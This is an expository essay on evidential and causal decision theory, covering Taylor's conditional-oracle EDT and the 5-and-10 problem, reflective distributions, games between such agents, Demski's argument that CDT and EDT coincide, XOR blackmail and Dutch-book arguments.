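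- If Q(m1 and n1) × Q(n2) > Q(m2 and n2) × Q(n1), the answer must be 1.
- If Q(m1 and n1) × Q(n2) < Q(m2 and n2) × Q(n1), the answer must be 0.

If Q(n1) and Q(n2) are both positive, dividing by their product turns each inequality into a comparison of conditional probabilities. If Q(n1) = 0, then Q(m1 and n1) is also 0, so both products in each inequality are zero. Neither rule then applies, and the oracle may give any answer. The same is true if Q(n2) = 0.

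A distribution Q weakly leads to a distribution Q′ if oracles drawn from Q′ give accurate answers to questions about Q. An agent certain that it will take the 5 can have a distribution that weakly leads to itself, so this condition doesn't rule out the bad solution to the 5-and-10 problem.

One reader of *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* suggested a form of the chicken rule. A reply pointed out that a conditional oracle can't safely answer whether a probability is exactly zero. If it could, a program could take an action exactly when its probability of doing so was zero, which would recreate the liar paradox.

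### Building the limit into the oracle

Taylor calls a distribution fully mixed if it gives every possible oracle a positive probability. The stricter relation, "leads to", takes three steps to construct:

1. Pair each fully mixed Q with every Q′ to which it weakly leads.
2. Add the limits of these pairs. If Qₙ approaches Q, Q′ₙ approaches Q′, and each Qₙ is fully mixed and weakly leads to Q′ₙ, then pair Q with Q′.
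3. For each Q, add every mixture of the distributions now paired with it.

Q leads to Q′ if the result includes the pair (Q, Q′), and Q is reflective if it leads to itself. Taylor proves that the last two steps add nothing when Q is fully mixed, and that leading to a distribution always implies weakly leading to it. The limits therefore add requirements only where the accuracy rules do not constrain the oracle.

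COEDT takes limits of the oracle's answers, not of conditional probabilities. It therefore still works when the conditional probabilities don't converge, because some subsequence of the answers always does.

A reflective distribution exists by Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. An ordinary fixed-point theorem requires a continuous function, but an accurate answer can jump from 0 to 1 when Q changes slightly. Kakutani's theorem instead allows a rule that assigns a set of points to each point. If the rule meets certain conditions, some point belongs to its own set. The distributions over finitely many oracles form a closed, bounded, convex region of the kind the theorem needs. Taylor then checks three properties of the sets:

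- No set is empty. For any Q, mix in a fully mixed distribution with weight 1/n. Each mixture weakly leads to something, and some subsequence of the results converges to a distribution to which Q leads.
- Each set is convex, meaning that it contains all mixtures of its members. The third step ensures this. Taylor thought the step might be unnecessary but had not proved it.
- The pairs form a closed set, so a limit of pairs is also a pair. The second step ensures this before mixing. Mixing preserves it because a fixed number of components is enough for any mixture, so one can choose a subsequence along which the components and their weights all converge.

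### Why the agent takes the 10

For the two bills, let U return 1 if the agent takes the 10 and 0 if it takes the 5. Let p be the probability under Q that the agent takes the 10. If Q is fully mixed, p lies strictly between 0 and 1, because some oracles tell the agent to take the 10 and others tell it to take the 5. The two products are:

Q(U = 1 and takes 10) × Q(takes 5) = p × (1 − p)

Q(U = 1 and takes 5) × Q(takes 10) = 0 × p = 0

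The upper product is larger, so the accurate answer is "take the 10". Every fully mixed Q therefore leads only to distributions under which the agent is certain to take the 10. The agent is also certain to take the 10 under limits and mixtures of such distributions, so every Q leads only to distributions of this kind. A reflective Q leads to itself, so p = 1.

| p | p × (1 − p) | Accurate answer under the two inequalities | Answer after taking limits |
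|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | either | take the 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.000999 | take the 10 | take the 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | take the 10 | take the 10 |
| 1 | 0 | either | take the 10 |

The proof relies on U computing the payoff from the action, so the bills rank the same way under every fully mixed distribution. It doesn't require the nearby distributions to be accurate about themselves. When p is 0.001, the agent almost always takes the 5, although an accurate oracle would lead it to take the 10. A reader of the post described Taylor's oracle as a limit of slightly wrong black boxes.

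This method can also supply the ratio that the limit definition left open in the earlier two-state example. Action A paid 20 in s1 and nothing in s2, and B paid 10 in both. Suppose U chooses the state by flipping its own coin, with probability 3/4 for s1. The coin is independent of the oracle, so s1 has probability 3/4 given A under every fully mixed distribution. A therefore has an expected payoff of 15, compared with 10 for B, so the agent takes A.

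COEDT also removes the exception in Newcomb's problem, where an EDT agent takes both boxes if it starts out certain that it will. If the predictor runs the agent's program with the same oracle, its prediction is always right. Under every fully mixed distribution, taking one box then pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000, so the agent takes one box.

Both results hold because only the agent's own choice depends on the oracle. When the payoff depends on two choices that each depend on the oracle, the better action can differ among the fully mixed distributions.

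### Chains of choices and a threat that never happens

A conditional oracle compares two options, so an agent with three or more actions has to choose in stages. Taylor splits the agent into a chain of links. Link 1 either takes the first action or passes control to link 2, and so on. Such a chain can fail in the same way as the players in Hammond's two-player game, because link 1 never passes control if it expects link 2 to choose badly.

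Taylor expected full mixing to prevent this, and offered a proof that a chain takes $15 when it can have $5, $10 or $15. The proof treats the value of the best choice as exactly 1. But in a fully mixed distribution the other link always has some chance of spoiling that choice, so the value is below 1, possibly far below.

Taylor later found a counterexample. Link 1 chooses between stopping, which is worth 0, and passing control. Link 2 chooses between options worth 1/2 and 1. The agent should obviously end up with 1, but there is a reflective distribution in which it always gets 1/2. For illustration, take these distributions, with n at least 3:

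Qₙ(link 1 stops, link 2 chooses 1) = 1/n

Qₙ(link 1 passes, link 2 chooses 1) = 1/n²

Qₙ(link 1 stops, link 2 chooses 1/2) = 1/n²

The remaining probability goes to link 1 passing and link 2 choosing 1/2. When n is 10, the probabilities are:

| | Link 2 chooses 1/2 | Link 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Link 1 passes | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Link 1 stops | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Given that link 2 chooses 1, link 1 has probably stopped, so the expected utility is 0.01/0.11, or about 0.09. Given that link 2 chooses 1/2, it is 0.5 × 0.88/0.89, or about 0.49, so link 2 chooses 1/2. For link 1, the expected utility is about 0.51 given that it passes and 0 given that it stops, so it passes. The same answers are accurate for every larger n. As n grows, Qₙ approaches certainty that link 1 passes and link 2 chooses 1/2, and this limit leads to itself.

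Link 1 in effect threatens to stop if link 2 chooses the better option. Carrying out the threat would be irrational and has probability zero, and both links have the same goal. The threat still leaves the agent with only half of what it could have had.

If the links' mistakes were independent, the threat would not work, because link 2 would value choosing 1 at the probability that link 1 passes, which approaches 1. Trembling-hand perfection assumes independent mistakes and so rules out this outcome, but a fully mixed oracle distribution may correlate mistakes in any way.

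If link 2 conditioned on having received control as well as on its own choice, it would compare exactly 1/2 with exactly 1 and choose correctly. But this doesn't help in a game where link 1 can take 1/2 or pass, and link 2 chooses between 0 and 1. Suppose link 1 almost always takes the 1/2, and when it does pass, link 2 usually chooses 0. Link 2 still correctly ranks 1 above 0, but link 1 values passing at almost 0 and so takes the 1/2.

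Taylor suggests an oracle that can give more than two answers. A reader similarly proposed one that takes the programs with the action left open and returns the best action. An agent with three actions could then ask a single question. All three actions would have their exact values under every fully mixed distribution, and the proof for the two bills would still apply. This doesn't help an agent that must make decisions at different times, or several agents with a common goal. Taylor considers the threats a serious problem in both cases.

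### Games between COEDT agents

When several COEDT agents play a game, they all consult the same randomly drawn oracle, so their moves may be correlated. If a reflective distribution gives every combination of moves a positive probability, each player must be indifferent among all her moves. Otherwise some player has a move that is strictly worse than another, and she never makes it when the oracle is accurate. The distribution would then lead only to distributions that exclude that move, and so not to itself. Conversely, if positive probabilities for all combinations of moves leave every player indifferent, the accuracy rules don't restrict the players' moves, and some reflective distribution produces those probabilities.

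Take a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, player 1's first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the probability is 2/9 that both players cooperate, 5/9 that both defect, and 1/9 for each of the other two outcomes. Cooperating is then worth 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 to either player, and defecting is worth 3 × 1/6 + 1 × 5/6, which is also 4/3. This distribution belongs to a family that Spohn found for this game in *Dependency equilibria*.

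Certain cooperation is also possible. Suppose both players defect with probability 1/n, each outcome in which only one defects has probability 1/n², and both cooperate the rest of the time. When n is 10, cooperating is worth about 1.98 and defecting about 1.18, because if one player defects, the other probably does too. Both therefore cooperate, with certainty in the limit. Certain defection is possible too. If each player cooperates by mistake with probability 1/n, independently of the other, defecting is better by exactly 1. COEDT allows both outcomes, and the players' final beliefs don't determine which one they reach.

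Spohn proves, more generally, that any pair of definite moves is an equilibrium in his sense if both players do at least as well as in some Nash equilibrium. He mixes the pair with a small, shrinking probability of the Nash equilibrium, so a player who deviates expects to be in the Nash equilibrium. Spohn says the correlation between the players' moves can come from a common cause, so neither move has to cause the other. COEDT agents have a common cause because they share an oracle.

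The difficulty is deciding which correlations to allow. *MIRIx Stanford report* had already defined an "evidential equilibrium" through limits and found that it allowed mutual cooperation. A commenter showed that this definition excluded very little, because an outcome qualified if, for each move a player could make, some response by the others left her no better off. A reply conceded that the definition was probably wrong and suggested perturbing the game, as trembling-hand perfection does.

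Threats in COEDT resemble those in the folk theorems for repeated games, which show that players can sustain many outcomes, including bad ones, by threatening to punish anyone who deviates. Threats may be more limited in COEDT. If a player makes a move of probability zero, the others may be punishing her, or she may be punishing one of them, so the harshest punishments can't always apply to everyone at once.

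One possible remedy is to require that no agent takes a strictly dominated action, even given that some other agents have taken unexpected but undominated ones. An action is strictly dominated in this sense if every possible world in which the agent takes it is worse for that agent than every world in which it doesn't. In the example with 0, 1/2 and 1, stopping is strictly dominated for link 1, so this rule would remove the threat. The rule would be less suitable for agents with conflicting interests, which may have reason to take dominated actions as a form of extortion.

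The game of chicken shows another limitation. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 4, 4 | 4, 5 |
| Straight | 5, 4 | 0, 0 |

If each agent independently goes straight with probability q, each gets 4 + q − 5q² on average. This average is highest at q = 0.1, where each gets 4.05. Two agents who knew they would choose the same q would want this one, but it isn't a COEDT equilibrium. When the other agent goes straight 10% of the time, going straight is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and swerving is worth 4, so both agents would go straight. COEDT compares the actions under a given distribution, without evaluating what would happen if both agents adopted a different one.

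The fully mixed equilibria of this game give each driver an expected payoff of 4. For example, the drivers could crash with probability 0.05, each go straight alone with probability 0.2, and both swerve with probability 0.55. It is also possible that one driver certainly swerves and the other certainly goes straight. Nobody has a simple description of all the equilibria in which some moves have probability zero, because these equilibria depend on the payoffs of those moves and on how the fully mixed distributions approach the limit.

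### Whether the agent still explores

Taylor presents COEDT as a fourth way to solve the 5-and-10 problem, alongside causal interventions, exploration, and reasoning about what would hold if the agent's logic were inconsistent. Taylor says that if COEDT has counterfactuals at all, they are cases in which the oracle distribution is slightly inaccurate and the agent occasionally takes the worse action.

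Demski thinks COEDT still involves exploration in a sense, because the agent learns from an infinite sequence of agents that explore less and less. These agents get ever closer to being COEDT agents, but none of them is one. He also uses the idea of logical time, which orders computations by which of them could inform which others. If each exploring agent comes at some finite logical time, the COEDT agent comes after them all. He also describes the COEDT agent as one that explores only if a random positive real number falls below a fixed infinitesimal, which never happens.

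The agent does the same thing under both descriptions. It gets its values by reasoning about a program that describes its decision problem, so it can't learn what is behind a red door from the imagined exploration.

The bad result in Taylor's counterexample arises because COEDT also accepts sequences in which the links coordinate their exploration. Demski's description could suggest that each part of an agent explores independently, as under ordinary epsilon exploration. Links that did so would find that choosing 1 is better than choosing 1/2, however rarely they explored. Taking limits removes the losses from exploration, but it also removes the randomising device that would have determined the correlations.

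Demski suspects that someone could exploit the systematic difference between a COEDT agent and the agents it learns from. Taylor similarly asks whether something like Troll Bridge could defeat COEDT. Suppose a troll asks the oracle whether the agent crosses with probability above 1/2, and blows up the bridge if the agent crosses when the answer is "no". Crossing safely is worth 1, staying put 1/2, and an explosion 0. Consider distributions in which the agent rarely crosses, and the oracle nearly always answers "no" when the agent crosses. Crossing is then worth almost nothing, so the accurate answers are "stay" for the agent and "no" for the troll. These answers reproduce the limit of the distributions, so never crossing is an equilibrium. Crossing safely every time is also an equilibrium, but COEDT doesn't guarantee it.

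### Taylor's other questions and later work

Taylor asked whether COEDT is optimal for single agents, for groups with a common goal, or in the weaker sense that no other outcome would be better for everyone. The chain in which COEDT gets only 1/2 shows that it isn't optimal for a single agent that chooses in stages, or for a group with a common goal. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma shows that it may leave everyone worse off than they would be under another available outcome.

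A mixture of two reflective distributions is not always reflective, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. Certain cooperation and certain defection are both reflective, but in an equal mixture of them, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1. Both actions have positive probability, so every nearby distribution also favours cooperating. The mixture therefore leads only to certain cooperation, which means it isn't reflective.

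Taylor also asked whether reflective distributions exist when there are infinitely many programs. There are then too many possible oracles to give each one a positive probability, so "fully mixed" needs a new definition, which could be that every finite list of answers has positive probability. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem to prove that ordinary reflective oracles exist for all queries. The same theorem might work for conditional oracles, but that needs its own proof.

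Other recent work on agents that predict themselves starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans the best course of action, but it treats its own actions as coming from outside the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant called joint AIXI that uses a single distribution to predict its actions and observations. Joint AIXI evaluates actions with that distribution's conditional probabilities, which makes it a kind of evidential agent. It never divides by zero, because the distribution gives every finite history a positive probability.

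A defined value can still be inaccurate. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that returns the agent's action, 0 or 1, as its reward. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of this rule. They don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence. Rescaling the distribution so that its probabilities add up to 1 solves the problem for deterministic environments.

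Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop a broader theory of Bayesian agents that predict their own actions and reason evidentially. Such an agent can treat its choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, so it can cooperate with a copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. Their equilibrium concepts draw partly on Spohn's. They prove that if the agents' initial hypotheses include the truth, the agents' predictions become accurate and the agents end up close to an equilibrium in which each does what is best given its own beliefs.

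This kind of learning doesn't by itself solve the 5-and-10 problem, because predictions become accurate only about what actually happens. If an agent starts out confident that any departure from its usual policy leads to disaster, that policy is best given its beliefs.

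## Whether the limit makes evidential and causal decision theory agree

COEDT gives an evidential agent a value for every action, including the ones it never takes. A CDT agent gets such values by supposing an intervention on its action. In a series of posts that began in 2017, Demski argued that the two methods should produce the same values for an agent that knows itself well enough. If so, a suitable limit would define EDT's values for actions of probability zero and also remove most of its disagreement with CDT.

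### Self-knowledge in place of intervention

EDT and CDT can disagree when an action is evidence about circumstances it doesn't affect, as carrying an umbrella was evidence of rain for the commuter. But if she carries it because of the forecast, then once she takes the forecast into account, carrying it is no further evidence of rain, and both theories use the same probability of rain.

Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey defended EDT along these lines. In his "tickle defence", Eells argued that if a hidden condition affects a choice by producing a feeling, such as a craving, the agent can notice the feeling, and the choice is then no further evidence of the condition. According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Eells held that enough self-knowledge stops EDT agents, in most cases, from choosing an action merely because it would be good news. Huttegger later developed a version in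 which the agent revises its beliefs about its own choice as it deliberates. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) argues that this version can't reconcile the two theories without further, questionable assumptions.

Demski's version, in *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, uses Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables connected by arrows. The parents of a variable are those with arrows pointing directly at it. Given the values of its parents, a variable is independent of everything that isn't downstream of it. A CDT agent reads the arrows as causes, and an EDT agent uses only the probabilities. Demski's net has a decision node D for the agent's mixed strategy, with an arrow to a node A for the action it actually takes. He makes four assumptions:

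- Compatibility: one net describes both the causal structure of the problem and the agent's probabilities.
- Exploration: the agent's strategy gives every action at least a small positive probability.
- Ratifiability: the agent knows its mixed strategy when it evaluates its actions, and the strategy still favours the best ones given that knowledge.
- Implementability: D is the only parent of A.

Let d be the agent's strategy, d(a) the probability it gives to action a, and K any circumstance that the action doesn't causally affect.

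1. By implementability, P(a given K and d) = d(a), whatever K is.
2. The ratio formula then gives P(K given a and d) = P(K given d) × d(a) / d(a).
3. By exploration, d(a) is positive, so it cancels and leaves P(K given d).
4. Intervening on A removes the arrow from D to A and leaves K alone, so the CDT agent, which also knows d, uses P(K given d) too.

By compatibility, both agents work out the effects of a in the same way, so they assign it the same expected utility.

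In Newcomb's problem, the limit leads the EDT agent to take both boxes, as the CDT agent does, so it will probably miss the million dollars. Suppose the predictor examines the agent's strategy and puts the million in the opaque box with probability 0.99 if the strategy usually takes one box, and with probability 0.01 if it usually takes both. An agent that knows it usually takes both gives the box a 0.01 chance of being full whichever action it considers, so it values taking one box at 10,000 dollars and taking both at 11,000. For an agent that knows it usually takes one box, the values are 990,000 and 991,000. Taking both is worth 1,000 dollars more in either case. Demski accepts this result, and thinks that agents should get the million by other means, such as choosing a policy before they learn anything about their situation.

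He extends the argument to agents that know their strategies only approximately. Suppose every strategy the agent considers possible gives each action a probability within 1% of the true one. The agent's action can then change the odds between two such strategies by at most about 2%. This could raise the probability of a full box from 50% to about 50.5%. The increase would be worth about $5,000, so the agent would take one box after all.

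Rare actions require even better self-knowledge, because the strength of an action as evidence depends on the ratio between its possible probabilities, not their difference. In Everitt and colleagues' parasite example, infection raised the probability of petting the kitten by only 0.001, but this doubled it, so petting the kitten was still evidence of infection.

### Replacing exploration with a limit

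Demski's proof needs exploration only so that d(a) cancels. As he points out, only EDT needs the assumption, because a CDT agent can evaluate an action of probability zero anyway. To do without exploration, we can approximate d by strategies d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on that give every action a positive probability. The cancellation works for each of them, so:

P(K given a and d) = the limit, as n grows, of P(K given dₙ)

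If the probability of K doesn't jump when the strategy changes slightly, this limit is P(K given d), the probability that CDT uses. Limits and hyperreals are equivalent in finite problems, so one can instead set d(a) to a positive infinitesimal and cancel it.

This supplies the ratio that was missing from the earlier example with actions A and B. If nothing but the strategy influences the action, the small probability of A must be split between s1 and s2 in the same proportions as the agent's overall probabilities for the two states. An agent that uses any other ratio is in effect assuming that whatever would make it take A is connected with the state. Implementability rules out this assumption, though the limit definition allows it. EDT and CDT therefore agree because of implementability, and the limit only extends their agreement to actions of probability zero. Demski raises the same difficulty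 in a note at the end of his post, where he writes that EDT can imitate CDT by adding a little artificial uncertainty, but asks how it knows in what way to add it.

Ratifiability was a further worry, because Demski hadn't shown that there is always a strategy the agent would still choose knowing it had adopted it. Without one, his theorem would be only vacuously true. In Allan Gibbard and William Harper's *Death in Damascus* problem, Death has predicted which of two cities the agent will be in tomorrow and will wait there. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) works through a version where survival is worth $1,000 and fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo costs $1. A CDT agent that is 90% sure it will stay values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899. If it were sure it would flee, it would prefer to stay. Its beliefs are stable only when it gives staying a probability of 0.5005,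 where both options are worth $499.50.

Taylor's theorem in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* shows that, for finite sets of programs, an evidential agent can always have beliefs that are consistent with the choices they lead to. Demski takes this as evidence that the required self-knowledge is feasible. But COEDT doesn't satisfy his other assumptions. The agent's action depends on which oracle is drawn as well as on the distribution over oracles, and other programs may consult the same oracle. A predictor that does so matches the agent's action even after we condition on the distribution. A COEDT agent therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem, while a CDT agent that knew the distribution and held the prediction fixed would take both.

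### Other influences on the action

Demski calls implementability the shakiest of his assumptions, but defends it by considering how an agent learns about causes. Suppose something upstream influences both the agent's supposedly random choices and a lamp. When the agent experiments, it finds that the lamp changes with its action and concludes that the action controls the lamp. It therefore draws an arrow from the action to the lamp, so its causal network satisfies implementability even if the true network doesn't.

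This explains why an agent might believe the assumption, but it doesn't make the assumption true. Demski grants that it requires an absurd degree of trust in the agent's randomising. He also gives a version without mixed strategies, in which D is the agent's own estimate of what it will do. In rock-paper-scissors against a good predictor, for example, a player who expects to play rock worries that her opponent will play paper, so she leans towards scissors, and so on. Her uncertainty comes from the incentives rather than from a randomising device. But this version still requires the action to depend only on D.

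This condition can fail when an accident causes the action. Suppose an agent normally takes the left of two paths, which is worth 0, and the right path is worth 10. With probability one in a million, a cosmic ray hits the agent, makes it go right and does damage worth −1,000. With probability one in a billion, the agent goes right by exploring. Given that the agent goes right, the probability that a ray hit it is 1,000/1,001, so the EDT value of the right path is about −989. The CDT value is almost exactly 10. The ray is a parent of the action, as the surgeon's unsteady hand was, so conditioning on the action raises the probability of the ray's other effects.

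A reader raised a more basic objection. If two copies of a deterministic agent are far apart but have the same information, anyone unsure what they will do should expect them to do the same thing. Demski's defence would treat the other copy's action as an effect of one's own, but the two actions can't both cause each other, and a Bayes net doesn't allow such loops. Demski replied that by CDT he meant a version in which causation includes logical connections. In this version, an agent should think of itself as controlling what its exact copy does, because both actions follow from the same algorithm.

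The reply changes what CDT recommends. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, ordinary CDT recommends defecting, because defecting yields 1 more whatever the copy does. If the agent controls its copy, CDT recommends cooperating, because mutual cooperation yields 2 and mutual defection yields 1. EDT also recommends cooperating, but without treating the connection as causal. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) explains that the agent's choice is evidence about its decision rule, and so about what its copy will do.

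Even if the agent is certain what both copies will do, the probability that the other cooperates given that this one does is not settled. If the agent is certain that both will defect, that probability is 0 in the limit when the copies' trembles are independent and 1 when they always coincide. Demski's theorem covers independent trembles, but for deterministic copies, trembles that coincide seem more accurate. Demski's reply makes CDT cooperate, so a defender of EDT will welcome it, but someone who thinks that only physical causes matter has no reason to accept it.

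### XOR blackmail

Demski himself found a harder case in XOR blackmail, which comes from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. In Soares and Levinstein's version, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her 1,000,000 dollars. An honest predictor who knows whether the rumour is true writes to her that exactly one of two things holds: either she has no termites and will pay him 1,000 dollars on receiving the letter, or she has termites and won't pay. He sends the letter only if this is true. ("XOR" is the logician's term for "one or the other but not both".)

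Suppose that termites have a prior probability of 1%, that the predictor is never wrong, and that the owner pays with probability e if she gets the letter. Then:

P(letter, termites, refuses) = 0.01 × (1 − e)

P(letter, no termites, pays) = 0.99 × e

The other two combinations can't occur once the letter has arrived. The table gives the probability of termites once she has read it.

| e | Given the letter | Given the letter and paying | Given the letter and refusing |
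|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.910 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 0.999 | 0 | 1 |
| limit as e approaches 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

EDT and CDT agents disagree in every row. An EDT agent uses the last two columns. For her, paying is worth −1,000 and refusing is worth −1,000,000, so she pays. A CDT agent uses the first column of probabilities for both actions, because paying can't remove termites, and she finds refusing better by 1,000 dollars.

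If the owner is certain to refuse, the letter makes her certain that she has termites. But in every distribution of the sequence, the rare cases where she pays are ones without termites, so the probability of termites given that she pays is 0, and so is its limit. The limit gives paying a definite value of −1,000, and refusing is not a stable choice for an evidential agent that uses it.

Knowing her own strategy doesn't help the owner, because the letter links her action to the termites. Before the letter arrives, whether she would pay is independent of whether she has termites. Together, these determine whether the predictor sends the letter, and learning about a common effect can make independent causes dependent. For example, suppose an alarm goes off after a burglary or an earthquake, but not after both. If we hear the alarm and learn that there was no burglary, we can infer that there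 was an earthquake.

Demski (2017), in *XOR Blackmail & Causality*, struggled to draw the problem as a Bayes net because the letter seemed to be both a parent and a child of the action. He solved this by adding a node for the agent's abstract action, which is what it does if it gets the letter. That node and the termites determine whether the letter is sent. If it is sent, the actual action copies the abstract one, and otherwise the agent pays nothing. In this net, an EDT agent that knows its own policy still treats its payment as evidence about the termites, while a CDT agent refuses to pay. Demski had expected to dismiss any exception to his theorem as an unfair problem in which the agent can't experiment properly, but he decided this one was a counterexample in spirit because it seems clear that paying doesn't cause the termites to be absent.

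Soares and Levinstein count the case as a fatal objection to EDT and note that the tickle defence doesn't apply to it. Someone who always pays loses an average of 10,000 dollars to termites and 990 to the predictor, while someone who always refuses loses only the 10,000. As *Termite dilemma* points out, the predictor can take money from every EDT owner who has no termites and can afford to pay, while a CDT owner gets the letter only when she has termites, so it serves as a free warning. A defender of EDT can correctly answer that everyone who pays on receiving the letter has a house without termites, but they get the letter only because they are the sort of people who pay.

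Demski thinks XOR blackmail calls for a decision about policy. If the owner chose her response before any letter arrived, even EDT would recommend refusing, because her policy is independent of the termites. That may be the right way to handle the problem, but it doesn't make the theories agree for an owner who decides after reading the letter.

### Kokotajlo's objection

In a comment on *XOR Blackmail & Causality*, Daniel Kokotajlo objected to using exploration to define the probabilities, because what follows from an action often depends on why the agent took it. If an agent defects because of its exploration step, its partner may forgive it and cooperate in future. The probability of future cooperation given defection is then well defined, but it is wrong for a deliberate defection.

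As with the surgeon's slips, making exploration rarer doesn't make the two theories agree. Suppose the partner forgives accidental defections 90% of the time and deliberate ones 10% of the time. For an agent that defects only when exploring, the limiting probability of forgiveness given defection is 0.9, while a CDT agent that almost never explores assigns forgiveness a probability of about 0.1.

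Kokotajlo asked whether treating conditional probabilities as basic would help. Demski replied that it would to some extent, but that getting good answers requires knowing a good deal about the structure of the situation. He thought that letting exploration shrink to zero works for an agent that can deduce this structure, but that one that has to learn it must sometimes actually explore.

### Arguments from learning and from betting

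XOR blackmail shows that the theories can differ, but a CDT agent may be making a mistake if the values it assigns to actions differ from its conditional expectations. Demski proposes that an agent shouldn't hold expectations that its experience could systematically correct. Suppose an agent plays matching pennies against an opponent who always predicts its move. Winning pays 1 and losing pays 0, so the agent always gets 0. If it holds the prediction fixed when it evaluates its moves, it may value each at 1/2, and it would then play even if it could take 1/4 instead. An EDT agent expects 0 from either move and takes the 1/4.

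Demski finds some support in theorems about when an agent has no reason to envy another agent's actions. The theorems assume, among other things, that the agent expects as much from acting in general as from the specific action it selects. This holds if the agent's CDT values equal its EDT values, but it also holds if the agent can predict its action, so the theorems don't require the two theories to agree. Demski accepts that these considerations apply only to actions the agent keeps taking.

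His strongest argument uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts although together they guarantee a loss. Suppose the agent will take action a with probability 0.01, and a is worth 10 according to EDT and 4 according to CDT.

1. Before the decision, a bookmaker offers a bet. If the agent takes a, it receives the utility it gets from the original problem minus 4. If it doesn't take a, the bet is void. The agent isn't yet choosing, so it uses its ordinary probabilities and values the bet at 0.01 × (10 − 4) = 0.06. It buys the bet for 0.04.
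2. When the agent chooses its action, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for 0.02. By its CDT values the bet is worth 4 − 4 = 0 if it takes a, and it is void otherwise. So the agent sells, whatever it does.

The agent has lost 0.02 and learned nothing in between. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents two related cases. In one, CDT recommends a single choice that loses money in expectation. The other extends this to a Dutch book over time.

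Whether the agent faces a sure loss depends on where the probability of 0.01 comes from. A commenter pointed out that if the agent takes action a only because an exploration step forces it to, it sells the bet only when it really chooses. When it explores, it may still hold the bet and collect the winnings, so it has no sure loss. Demski replied that CDT is meant to advise all agents, including ones that explore, and that it advises selling in every case. This reply makes the objection about what CDT recommends rather than what the agent loses.

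The argument weakens as a becomes less likely. With these stakes, the bet is worth 6p before the decision, where p is the probability of a, and the bookmaker can extract at most that much. At p = 0.000001, that is 0.000006. The bookmaker could raise the stakes, but large bets might change the agent's choice, and the argument assumes that they don't. At p = 0, the bet is worth nothing whatever the stakes.

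Demski concedes this. In the usual theory of Dutch books, any sure loss shows that an agent is irrational, so CDT and EDT would have to agree for every positive p. He suggests that small losses may matter less for agents with limited computing power, and that such agents could tolerate larger disagreements about less likely actions. On either view, there is no sure loss when p is exactly zero. One could add a requirement that values not jump when p reaches zero, but the bets don't justify it.

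Demski also tries reversing the bets. Suppose a limit gives action a an EDT value of 10, and the agent is certain not to take a. The bookmaker pays the agent a tiny sum to accept a bet under which the agent receives its utility minus 10 if it takes a. When the agent chooses, its CDT value for the bet, if it takes a, is 4 − 10 = −6, so it would rather take a and pay 1 to cancel the bet than take a and keep the bet. But the agent doesn't take a, so the bet is void and the bookmaker loses the tiny sum. Demski considers the agent's preference "moderately damning" for CDT, though it isn't a Dutch book.

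*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) suggests that CDT is vulnerable because it lets outcomes the agent knows to be impossible affect the decision. In XOR blackmail, for example, the CDT owner's value for paying includes the outcome where she pays and has termites, although the letter rules that out. She can reply that the letter rules it out only because of what she will actually do, and that she is asking what would happen if she did something else. The original dispute between evidential and causal decision theory is whether an agent should set such knowledge aside, and no bet can settle it when the action has probability zero.

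### A case where even exploration fails

In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski observes that each of his arguments seems to assume that actions have positive probability, and he gives a case where exploration can't ensure this. A perfect predictor simulates the agent facing two transparent boxes, the first containing 100 dollars and the second 1,000. If the simulated agent takes only the second box, the real agent faces the same two full boxes. Otherwise, the real agent finds the second box empty. A real agent that sees two full boxes therefore never takes both, even by exploring, because the simulated agent explores in the same way.

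An agent that learns from experience can then believe anything about taking both full boxes, because it never tests the belief. If it thinks this would be disastrous, it takes one box and gets 1,000 dollars each time. If it thinks this would be wonderful, it almost never sees two full boxes.

A limit would supply a value, but that value depends on what is allowed to err with small probability. Suppose the predictor makes mistakes with probability 1/n. Taking both full boxes is then worth 1,100 dollars for every n, so the agent prefers to take both and usually finds the large box empty. Demski prefers to have the agent assign some probability to being in the predictor's simulation. If it takes both boxes in the simulation, the real agent gets 100 dollars, so it has a reason to take only one. He concluded that this approach was better than the claim that CDT equals EDT, though he later stopped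 endorsing the direction it pointed in.

### What each side can accept

A defender of CDT can accept Demski's theorem, because it applies only where nothing but the agent's strategy influences the action, and in that case conditional probabilities give the same values as CDT. She can also accept limits as a way to describe an intervention, as long as the trembles are independent of everything the action doesn't cause. She doesn't have to accept the EDT value of paying in XOR blackmail if she is certain to refuse, because the betting argument then gives her no reason to, but the argument is a problem for her if she is slightly unsure of her choice. Even Demski, who thinks CDT and EDT values should usually match, doesn't conclude that CDT is redundant. He says that in Troll Bridge an agent can keep its CDT values equal to its conditional expectations and still cross, whereas an agent that reasons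 directly from the conditional expectations can't.

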